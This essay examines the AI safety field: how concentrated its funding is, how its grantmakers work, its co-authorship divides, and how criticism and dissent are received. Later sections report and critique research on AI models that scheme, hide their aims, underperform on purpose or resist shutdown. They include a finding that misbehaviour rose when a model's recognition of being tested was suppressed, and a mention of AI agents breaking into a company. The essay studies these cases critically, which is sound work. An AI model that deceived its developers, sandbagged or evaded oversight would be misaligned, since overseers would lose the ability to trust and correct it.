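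## How does AI safety differ from an academic field?

Many AI safety researchers work at nonprofits funded by donations, so unlike most of Warren Weaver's grantees, they have no university salary to fall back on. Others work for the companies that build the AI systems they study. Most of the evidence on small scientific fields comes from universities, journals and government agencies, which play a smaller part in AI safety.

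### Who pays for AI safety

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists the field's main funders. Manifund is itself a small funder. Its edition of 1 November gives these figures for AI safety alone, in millions of dollars:

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
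| Astralis Foundation | not given | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 |
| Five smaller funders | 17 | 53 |
| Total | 566 | 1,852 |

Coefficient Giving accounts for about 72 percent of the 2025 total and 54 percent of the 2026 total. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Economists often measure concentration by dividing 1 by the sum of the squared shares, which gives the number of equal-sized funders that would be just as concentrated. The result is about 1.8 for 2025 and 3.0 for 2026.

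Many of the figures are best guesses. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) puts the funder's 2025 total at $351 million, which would lower its share to 69 percent. Coefficient Giving gave $168 million in 2024 and committed $352 million in August 2026 alone. The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is especially uncertain because the foundation has not published a list of its AI safety grants.

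The funders also overlap. Moskovitz is providing $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, is providing most of the rest. If Coefficient's total doesn't already include that $29 million, Moskovitz and Tuna's share of the 2026 funding is closer to 56 percent.

The largest omission is what AI companies spend on their own safety teams, so Coefficient's share of all AI safety spending must be lower than 72 or 54 percent. Researchers outside the companies mostly can't get that money, so the philanthropic total is a better guide to their alternatives. These have improved, since the funders other than Coefficient expect to give $852 million in 2026, up from $157 million.

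### Safety and ethics researchers

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) measured how often safety researchers write papers with people in AI ethics, a neighbouring field that studies present harms such as biased algorithms. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, then used 216 keywords and a language model to find 6,442 papers on safety or ethics. They labelled each author by the keywords in that author's papers.

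Among authors with at least two such papers, 83.1 percent of co-author ties joined two people from the same group, a measure known as homophily. If authors had chosen one another regardless of group, the figure would have been about 50 percent.

Part of this difference comes from the method, because a joint paper helps to decide both authors' labels. Suppose two people have three papers each, one of which they wrote together, and a coin toss decides whether each paper is about safety or ethics. If each person is labelled by the topic of most of her papers, the two will get the same label 62.5 percent of the time, even though neither prefers to work with her own group. Roytburg and Miller checked their result by shuffling the labels among authors, but shuffling also removes the similarity that joint papers create, so the check can't detect it. A simpler count avoids this problem. Only 9.5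 percent of the papers matched keywords from both fields.

The 1 percent of authors with the most co-authors, about 46 people, were on 58.0 percent of the shortest chains of co-authors connecting a safety researcher with an ethics researcher. Shuffling the safety and ethics labels among researchers only lowered the figure to 52.9 percent. Most of the concentration therefore comes from a few people having very many co-authors, and little from the divide between safety and ethics.

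The study leaves out preprints and forum posts, where much AI safety work is published, so it misses people who write only on forums. If those people rarely work with ethics researchers, the real divide is wider than the study shows. The study also measures safety researchers' ties to a neighbouring field, so it is only indirect evidence of how closely safety researchers are tied to one another.

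### A community with its own institutions

According to a summary by Princeton CITP, a university centre for technology policy, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues argue that several overlapping communities have merged into one "AI safety epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. Many of its ideas come from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Ahmed and colleagues concluded that the community's careers advice, web forums, forecasts of AI progress, research and prize competitions reinforce one another. For example, a student may meet the same assumptions in careers advice, on a forum and in a competition.

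This describes one community without a comparison group. Physicists also recruit students and teach them what the field takes for granted, so these practices alone don't show that AI safety is unusually closed or that its claims are wrong.

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* makes a stronger criticism. It reports that a close-knit group of donors funds many of the field's training programmes, and that researchers in the San Francisco Bay Area commonly have close friends and partners at other safety groups or AI companies. The writer's sources said people generally handle the resulting conflicts of interest in good faith, but the article warns that groupthink can still be mistaken for truth when funders and researchers live and work so close together.

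The article discloses that Coefficient is Transformer's main funder. This makes the criticism more credible, since the writer had a reason to soften it. The article also shows that Coefficient's grantees can criticise the field in public, though it is no evidence of what criticism other grantees have withheld.

### Grants that start with the funder

In most of the funding competitions that sociologists and economists have studied, researchers applied for money and a panel chose among them. Coefficient, by contrast, usually finds its grantees through its own research. In *ai safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, one of its grantmakers says the team funds some proposals and renews past grants, but increasingly decides which organisation should exist and then looks for a founder. The team closed a call for proposals to free staff for this, although Coefficient does run calls for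 particular kinds of work. Funders that take general applications expect to provide only about 8 percent of the money on Manifund's 2026 list.

Without a ranked list of applicants, nobody can compare those who narrowly won with those who narrowly lost, so favouritism is harder to detect. Early success could also lead to further success in a different way. In the data of Traag and colleagues, early winners seemed to do better mainly because they applied again more often. At Coefficient, staff encourage their strongest grantees to ask for larger sums, so a past grant helps directly.

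Headhunting can reach people who would never have applied, but it disadvantages people the funder has never heard of. In 2026 Coefficient approved $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute, 12 days after first talking to him. Tsimerman holds a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. Someone less famous with an equally good plan would probably have taken longer to convince a funder. A typical grant at Coefficient now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it, so a single good or bad impression matters a lot.

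Being known is still an advantage when anyone can apply for funding. Zvi Mowshowitz, who has recommended grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, wrote in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* that he didn't have time to seriously investigate all the promising applications, so "substantial reliance on heuristics" was inevitable. An applicant's reputation is an obvious shortcut for a reviewer with so little time.

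Small, fast grants give unknown people another way into AI safety. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, had made 1,181 "rapid grants" by November 2026, averaging about $3,000 each. Manifund's *regranting in 2026 now more than ever* (2026) describes Timaeus, a group that started in 2023 with $143,000 from regrantors, people who give away a donor's money at their own discretion. Timaeus later merged with Resolution, which received Coefficient's largest AI safety grant, $160 million. Manifund counts this as a success for regranting. It may be one, but cumulative advantage could produce the same outcome, and there is no record of what equally promising groups would have done with the $143,000.

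### Short grants and well-paid exits

Few people at AI safety nonprofits have anything like tenure. Coefficient's recent large grants include more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical laboratory, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. Without tenure, an employee who publicly attacks the main donor may put her colleagues' jobs at risk as well as her own, which encourages silence. But tenure might help less than expected, since tenured psychology professors were about as reluctant as untenured ones to share controversial opinions.

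The availability of jobs at AI companies should make researchers bolder towards donors. According to Transformer, the average computer science doctoral stipend is about a fifth of the median salary of OpenAI's technical staff. A machine-learning researcher who loses a grant can therefore often earn more by moving to a company. This option helps policy researchers who can't train models much less.

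The option of moving to a company can also make researchers careful about what they say about the companies. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff checked papers and blog posts before publication, mostly for how they would look. He said this affected which projects people took on, because nobody wants to spend months on a paper that the company may not let them publish. A researcher who moves from a nonprofit to a company may therefore stop worrying about donors but avoid topics that the company might not let them publish on.

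### Forums instead of referees

Researchers in AI safety often argue in public within days of a post appearing. When the Coefficient grantmaker appealed for job applicants, a commenter who had evaluated grants for another fund asked why several well-known groups still needed money if Coefficient had so much. Another noted that the young recruits the grantmaker cited had all gone to Harvard or Oxford. A third called Coefficient's old grant to OpenAI "fairly terrible with the benefit of hindsight". The grantmaker replied at length to the first commenter.

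Such exchanges make it harder for a funder's mistakes to go unnoticed, and few grant agencies have had to defend themselves this way. But the threads leave out anyone who stayed silent because they hoped for a grant. Forum readers can also usually see who wrote a post, and in the mailing-list experiment, internet drafts seemed to get more discussion when they carried a known name.

Peer review is optional in AI safety. Conferences take about three months or more to publish a paper, which many researchers think is too slow. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal quoted in Transformer, has heard other reasons from researchers who don't submit papers, including "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me."

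A hostile referee can't suppress an unpopular idea when researchers can publish without permission. The evidence on editors and their colleagues therefore applies to only part of the field. However, an author without an editor has to find her own readers, which is easier for well-known people. Researchers also lose the scrutiny of readers from other fields. Some language researchers complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how AI models work internally, keep reinventing existing methods because they don't engage with the usual conferences.

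Some forums have their own gatekeepers. Anyone can post on LessWrong, the main forum, but joining its offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum, requires "significant trust" from existing members. The Alignment Forum's moderators say that working on AI alignment professionally is not enough to qualify.

### Donors with a stake in the companies

The OpenAI Foundation owns about 26 percent of OpenAI, a stake worth around $130 billion in March 2026, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). Research that led governments to restrict OpenAI's products could shrink the foundation's endowment. The foundation could protect its endowment through industrial selection, by preferring researchers who already think better engineering is enough.

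Several donors have tried to reduce this conflict. Forbes India's *Change agents* reports that Tuna and Moskovitz moved their stake in the AI company Anthropic, worth about $500 million in November 2025, into a nonprofit vehicle. They can no longer profit from it personally, but the returns still go to philanthropy, so they will have more to give if Anthropic does well. Coefficient went further in October 2026 with its future investments in AI companies. By default, it will donate the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that distributes mosquito nets. The foundation announced the arrangement in *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026). The Astralis Foundation refuses money from major AI companies and their employees.

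Donors with such stakes do pay for scrutiny. Redwood's chief scientist helped investigate how OpenAI's agents broke into the company Hugging Face in July 2026. But *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) argues that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on what those companies are worth. It reports that Coefficient's chief executive expected AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI listed their shares. Anthropic has since listed its shares, according to *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026).

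Having several funders protects a researcher less if the funders all lose money at the same time. Suppose each of three funders has a 10 percent chance of collapsing. If the collapses are independent, the chance of losing all three is 0.1 percent, but if all three depend on the same few companies, it is close to 10 percent. Chen suspects that Moskovitz and Tallinn are both heavily exposed to AI. The figure of 3.0 equal-sized funders may therefore make the field look safer than it is. AI safety already lost one large funder in 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt and the fund it supported closed.

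### Little time and rapid growth

Many people in AI safety think that AI systems powerful enough to transform the world may arrive within a few years. Coefficient gives this as a main reason for making decisions faster. If they are right, it can be sensible to neglect rival approaches that would be worth pursuing according to Zollman's models.

Suppose the field's usual approach produces 10 units of progress a year. Trying a rival approach takes a year and produces nothing, but there is a 20 percent chance that the rival will produce 20 units a year afterwards. Over *T* years, the usual approach yields 10*T*. Trying the rival first yields an average of 12(*T* − 1), because the field then uses whichever approach is better. The trial is worthwhile only if more than six years remain. It raises the expected total from 100 to 108 units with ten years left, but lowers it from 30 to 24 with three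 years left.

The belief that time is short thus discourages transient diversity and slow checks such as peer review. Part of the field can still try the rival approach while the rest carries on, which loses less than in the example. Coefficient divides its own staff in a similar way, with one team planning for AI that transforms the world within a few years and the others hedging across longer periods. If the whole field acted on a short deadline that turned out to be wrong, it would have dropped rival approaches that it had time to test.

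The field's rapid growth partly offsets how close-knit it is. New organisations create posts for people who would otherwise sit in the forty-first chair, and newcomers have had less time to form friendships and owe favours. Applications to MATS, a training programme that pairs beginners with mentors, have risen about twentyfold in three years. But MATS is now nearly as hard to get into as Harvard, so its mentors have become important gatekeepers. They also pass on their own methods, as the teachers do in Holman and Bruner's simulation. Early luck also matters more when there are so many newcomers, as in the urn model.

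The number of grantmakers has not kept up with the amount of money. A new grantmaker at Coefficient would probably distribute more than $30 million in their first year. In *The Flood*, Leicht counts only a handful of American AI policy advocacy groups able to use the money that newly rich AI company employees may soon give away. Leicht thinks these groups have strong reasons to protect their position.

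### What outsiders can test

Some claims in AI safety are easy for a stranger to check. In August 2026 the AI company Thinking Machines Lab offered up to $50,000 in computing credits per project for safety research on open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The company's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) includes the question of whether training can improve a model's ability to defend computer systems while barely improving its ability to attack them. An unknown researcher can run that experiment and publish the data, and others can repeat it. Her reputation should then matter little, much as it did for laser builders, whose lasers could be tested by whether they vaporised concrete.

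Results on a company's unreleased model are harder to check, because the company decides who gets access. Some important claims are also about systems that don't exist yet. For example, some researchers fear that a much more capable AI would scheme, that is, hide its real aims from its developers and work against them. If today's models behave well in a test, they may be harmless, not yet capable of scheming, or aware that they are being tested. If they behave badly, it may be because the researchers set up a situation that no real user would create.

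Research on scheming faces a problem close to the experimenters' regress, because people may judge a test by whether it gave the answer they expected. A group of critics quoted by Transformer compares this research with the ape-language experiments of fifty years ago. They warn that a small, tight-knit set of authors who already expect dangerous AI may read too much into what models do. Sceptics have the same problem, since they can dismiss every worrying result as an artefact of the test. Until the two sides agree in advance on what would count as scheming, outsiders will have to rely largely on the reputations of the people making the claims.

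## How does dissent fare in AI safety?

Nobody appears to have published an anonymous survey asking AI safety researchers or grantees whether they hold back criticism of their funders. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) interviewed 17 experts, partly because many of the field's opinions exist only "in people’s heads and in lunchtime conversations", but the interviews were about strategy. The evidence on dissent is therefore mostly testimony from people who criticised the field or say they were afraid to.

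A survey would be hard to run, because a grantee with a specific complaint may identify herself by describing it. A partial solution is to ask only whether respondents have withheld criticism, and have each one secretly toss a coin, answer "yes" if it lands heads, and answer truthfully if it lands tails. A "yes" then doesn't reveal whether that person has withheld criticism. If a share *y* says yes, the estimated share who have withheld criticism is 2*y* − 1. With 200 respondents and 60 percent saying yes, the estimate is 20 percent, give or take 14 points. A direct question would have a margin of about 6 points, but only if people answered it honestly.

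### Two critics of existential-risk studies

Existential-risk studies examines threats that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its future. It overlaps with AI safety and shares some of its donors. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) argued that the field's methods were unsuited to their purpose and might even increase the danger. They mainly criticised what they called the techno-utopian approach, which they thought built contestable values into its analysis of risks.

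Carla Zoe Cremer described the paper's reception in *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. More than 20 people had reviewed drafts, and she and Luke Kemp had picked about half of them expecting disagreement. Many were helpful. Others, often senior scholars, tried to stop publication, largely because they feared it would offend major funders. Cremer wrote that she and Kemp had lost friends, collaborators and mentors over the disputes. Some people thanked them privately but didn't want their names connected with the paper's arguments.

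This is one side's account. It doesn't name the people who applied the pressure or mention a lost grant, and Cremer wrote that she and Kemp didn't know whether the fears about funders were justified. In her telling, the pressure came from colleagues who were guessing what funders would think, which can happen even if the funders are tolerant.

Several funders replied under the post. William MacAskill, a philosopher and one of effective altruism's founders, said he was sorry and offered to help pay for critical work. A commenter from Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, wrote that whoever had warned the pair about angry funders didn't speak for that organisation. The head of EA Funds, a smaller grantmaker, said he was interested in funding critiques. These promises make it embarrassing to punish a critic openly, but they are hard to check because a rejected applicant can rarely tell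 whether the funder disliked her criticism or her proposal.

Some readers thought the paper was simply weak. One wrote that it covered too much and skipped obvious counterarguments, such as the case for developing protective technologies before dangerous ones. Cremer answered that critics wanted the paper to be both narrower and more comprehensive, and that nobody asked this of more orthodox work. Both could be right, because a flawed dissenting paper can still get harsher treatment than an orthodox paper with the same flaws. To find out, someone would have to send reviewers two versions of a paper that argue equally well for opposite conclusions.

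The same reader thought that people who consistently make bad arguments should eventually lose their funding. Others replied that funders struggle to tell bad work from work they disagree with, a problem Travis and Collins called cognitive particularism. Another commenter stayed anonymous because open disagreement "would probably destroy any prospects" of a job or grant in the movement. This comment shows that at least one person was afraid, but not that the fear was justified.

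Cremer's post had also called for whistle-blower protection and less reliance on technology billionaires. Less than a year later FTX collapsed, and Cremer repeated her criticism for a wider audience in *How effective altruists ignored risk* (2023). She and Kemp discussed possible reforms on the podcast Critiques of EA (2023), whose notes link to a reply arguing that the community doesn't own its donors' money. Both critics continued to speak publicly, but they may have been unusually willing to accept the consequences.

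### Scheming and the ape-language experiments

In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the AI Security Institute, a British government body, criticised research on whether AI models scheme. They compared it with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes.

A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" when she saw a swan. Her trainers and others collected anecdotes like this but didn't work out how often such combinations would occur by chance. The psychologist Herbert Terrace had hoped his own chimpanzee, Nim, would learn language, but when he went through the recordings systematically, he found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting Nim's signs. Funders withdrew from the field after he published his results.

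Summerfield and colleagues think that many studies of scheming likewise rely on anecdotes, lack proper controls, have no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and exaggerate their findings. In one experiment, researchers told a model to give wrong answers to questions about dangerous information, and it did. They presented this as a warning that models might hide their abilities, but the model may have been following instructions. In other experiments, a model has to complete a task and also let itself be shut down, and the result sounds alarming if it wavers. A model might waver in the same way, without alarming anyone, if it were told to recommend one dessert but informed that another was better.

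The critics also warned of groupthink, because a small set of overlapping authors from a close-knit community had written most of the papers. They didn't count the shared authors, so this is an informed impression. Overlapping authorship doesn't make a result wrong, but ten papers may share one mistaken assumption, much as several gravitational-wave detectors could have shared one flaw. The criticisms of method are stronger than the charge of groupthink, because anyone can check them against the published experiments.

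The Vox reporter Sigal Samuel, quoted in Transformer, was sympathetic to the critics and thought they wanted more rigour precisely because they took the risks seriously. Summerfield and colleagues say the same about themselves. They also praise the field for sharing its data and code and for starting to use better controls.

Later experiments have partly answered one of the critics' objections, that a model that can tell test transcripts from real conversations doesn't necessarily know when it is being tested itself. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a post by a Google DeepMind interpretability team, describes an experiment by Anthropic on its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model misbehaved in 0 percent of Anthropic's usual alignment tests, but in about 8 percent when researchers weakened the internal signal associated with recognising a test. The critics had asked for this kind of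 control, which compares the same model before and after the signal was weakened, although weakening it may also have disturbed the model in other ways.

Researchers no longer have to rely only on invented scenarios, because OpenAI's agents broke into a real company in 2026. People can still disagree about whether the break-in was scheming.

### Did grantmakers inflate interpretability?

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, made a more direct accusation about funders. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) wrote that the attention mechanistic interpretability gets should depend on its track record and not mainly on "the sentiments of Anthropic leadership and associated grantmakers".

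Most of the article is about that track record. One popular method produced much the same explanations after researchers had replaced parts of the model with random numbers. Researchers spent months studying a large DeepMind model and only partly explained how it did one task. Sparse autoencoders, which are meant to break a model's activity into a few understandable features, were worse than a simple baseline at spotting harmful requests.

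However, Hendrycks and Hiscott gave no evidence for the influence of grantmakers. They didn't report how much money interpretability had received or compare its funding with that of other areas. Hendrycks also promotes a rival approach, representation engineering. He is editor-in-chief of AI Frontiers, which ran the article, and his centre funds the publication, according to its *Dan Hendrycks* page.

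Two interpretability researchers conceded that their field had fallen short of some of its aims. Neel Nanda, who leads DeepMind's interpretability team, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that the ambition to understand models fully hadn't worked out very well. He still didn't want the field to shrink massively, because he saw a high chance that it would be moderately important. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, admitted that he still had no success story for AI safety. But he warned against dismissing a whole area, since many people once mocked neural networks as a dead end. Neither addressed the claim about grantmakers in these remarks.

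Part of the dispute is about what counts as interpretability. Nanda's team compared sparse autoencoders with probes, a much older and simpler technique for finding a particular piece of information in a model's activity. Nanda counts the success of probes as a success for interpretability, while Hendrycks and Hiscott count the failure of sparse autoencoders against it.

In December 2025, Nanda explained in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that his team had given up trying to reverse-engineer whole models. The team admitted in its post that it had made significant tactical errors in its 2024 work on sparse autoencoders. Hendrycks thanked Nanda in a comment, since most people change course quietly. He also blamed the community's "genius worship culture" and said Chris Olah, a pioneer of the method, was a close friend of the community's inner circle.

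Some signs suggest that money mattered. *The Story So Far* reports that the field received tens of millions of dollars. Transformer quoted two academics joking about why anyone would work in the field: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza."

But the early results also attracted people. Nanda says he joined after seeing Olah's work on neurons in image models that respond to curves. Google employs Nanda's team, so donors can't directly explain the team's interest. The team began to move away from sparse autoencoders in March 2025, after only about a year of concentrated work on them. If Hendrycks is right about grantmakers, groups that depend on donors should have been slower to change course than company teams with the same results, but nobody seems to have checked this.

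### A funder as the only buyer

Jack Lewars, who advises large donors, argued in 2026 that a dominant funder resembles a monopsony, a market with only one buyer. He would prefer two funders of Coefficient Giving's current size to one twice as large. He considers the number of funders a poor test of concentration and would instead ask whether another funder could take over if a grantee's main one withdrew. For many of Coefficient's grantees, he thinks none could.

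Lewars said he had been in strategy meetings where organisations asked what Coefficient Giving would think of an idea. He didn't say how often this happened or whether any of the organisations worked on AI safety, and his own fund is in global health. Asking what a funder wants can also be ordinary planning rather than self-censorship, and Kempner made the same point about scientists and their grants.

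Lewars would benefit if donors took his advice, because he runs an advisory firm as well as the fund. He disclosed this and told readers to discount his argument accordingly.

The most serious objection, which he discusses himself, is that a project needs only one funder's approval. If several funders decide independently, a harmful project will eventually reach one that overestimates its value, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse. In AI safety, such a project might accidentally help companies build dangerous systems sooner.

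If each of *n* independent funders would back a given project with probability *a*, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − *a*)ⁿ.

The table shows what happens to 90 useful and 10 harmful proposals if each funder has a 60 percent chance of backing each useful proposal and a 5 percent chance of backing each harmful one, and money is not a constraint.

| Independent funders | Useful projects funded | Harmful projects funded |
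|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 76 | 1.0 |
| 15 | 90 | 5.4 |

Adding a second funder brings about 45 more useful projects for every additional harmful one. Going from two funders to fifteen brings only about three more useful projects for every additional harmful one. On these numbers, two funders are better than one unless a harmful project does more than about 45 times as much damage as a useful one does good. Someone who worries mainly about human extinction might think some projects are that dangerous.

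Lewars answers that a few large funders could consult each other, whereas a lone funder has no peer to talk it out of a bad grant. Consulting reduces the risk of bad grants, but it also makes the funders less independent. A critic who has annoyed one funder gains little from the existence of a second if the second asks the first for its opinion of her. To protect her, the funders would have to share their concerns about harmful projects without adopting each other's views of people.

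### Criticism that funders pay for

Funders have also rewarded disagreement. In 2022 effective altruists offered $100,000 in prizes for criticism of their movement. The following year, Open Philanthropy gave $225,000 to six essays that could change its views on AI. One winner argued that, unless something unusual happened in training, there was less than a 1 percent chance that advanced AI would deceive its developers to pursue its own goals. Open Philanthropy was spending heavily to prevent dangers of this kind. Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient, has also criticised how close the field's funders and researchers are.

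Prominent researchers attack one another's work in public too. Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, complained in a comment on the DeepMind team's post that large parts of the field weren't even trying to solve the problem of misaligned AI, and wrote, "man, everyone sure seems to have given up". Another commenter replied that most progress in the world comes from the kind of modest steps he was dismissing. Ngo thanked one of his critics and toned down parts of his comment.

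People criticise the funders by name as well. *An Opinionated Review of Many AI Safety Funders (with recommendations)* praises the Survival and Flourishing Fund for supporting most of the work its author finds useful, but faults how it handles grants to individuals. According to the review, another funder's donor had vetoed some areas, including policy groups willing to work with the political right. Differences in donors' tastes can help a dissenter, because work that one donor rules out may appeal to another, but they help less where two funds rely on the same donor.

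These examples are better documented than most of the complaints, since anyone can read the essays and comments. They show that the field tolerates a lot of argument about ideas. But a contest rewards the criticism its organisers ask for. An essay on the probability of deceptive AI is much less risky for its author than a report that a funder's favourite organisation has wasted its grant.

### What visible criticism and silence can tell us

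People tend to publish criticism when they expect it to do them little harm. Imagine 50 researchers who disagree with a funder's forecasts and 50 who think one of its staff is incompetent. If 40 of the first group and 2 of the second speak up, a reader will find 42 critics, and nearly all of them may be doing fine. The reader will learn very little from this about what would have happened to the 48 people who kept quiet about the staff member if they had spoken up.

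Several of the critics discussed here also had some protection. Summerfield and colleagues had government jobs, Potts is a professor at Stanford, and Hendrycks runs his own organisation. Cremer and Kemp were early in their careers, and they are the ones who reported losing mentors and collaborators.

Silence is just as hard to interpret. A researcher may say nothing because she agrees with the funder, has no time, or thinks someone else has already made the point. Suppose 30 percent of researchers are afraid to criticise a funder, and 90 percent of them stay silent, compared with 80 percent of the rest. The chance that a silent researcher is afraid is then about 33 percent, only slightly higher than the 30 percent for all researchers.
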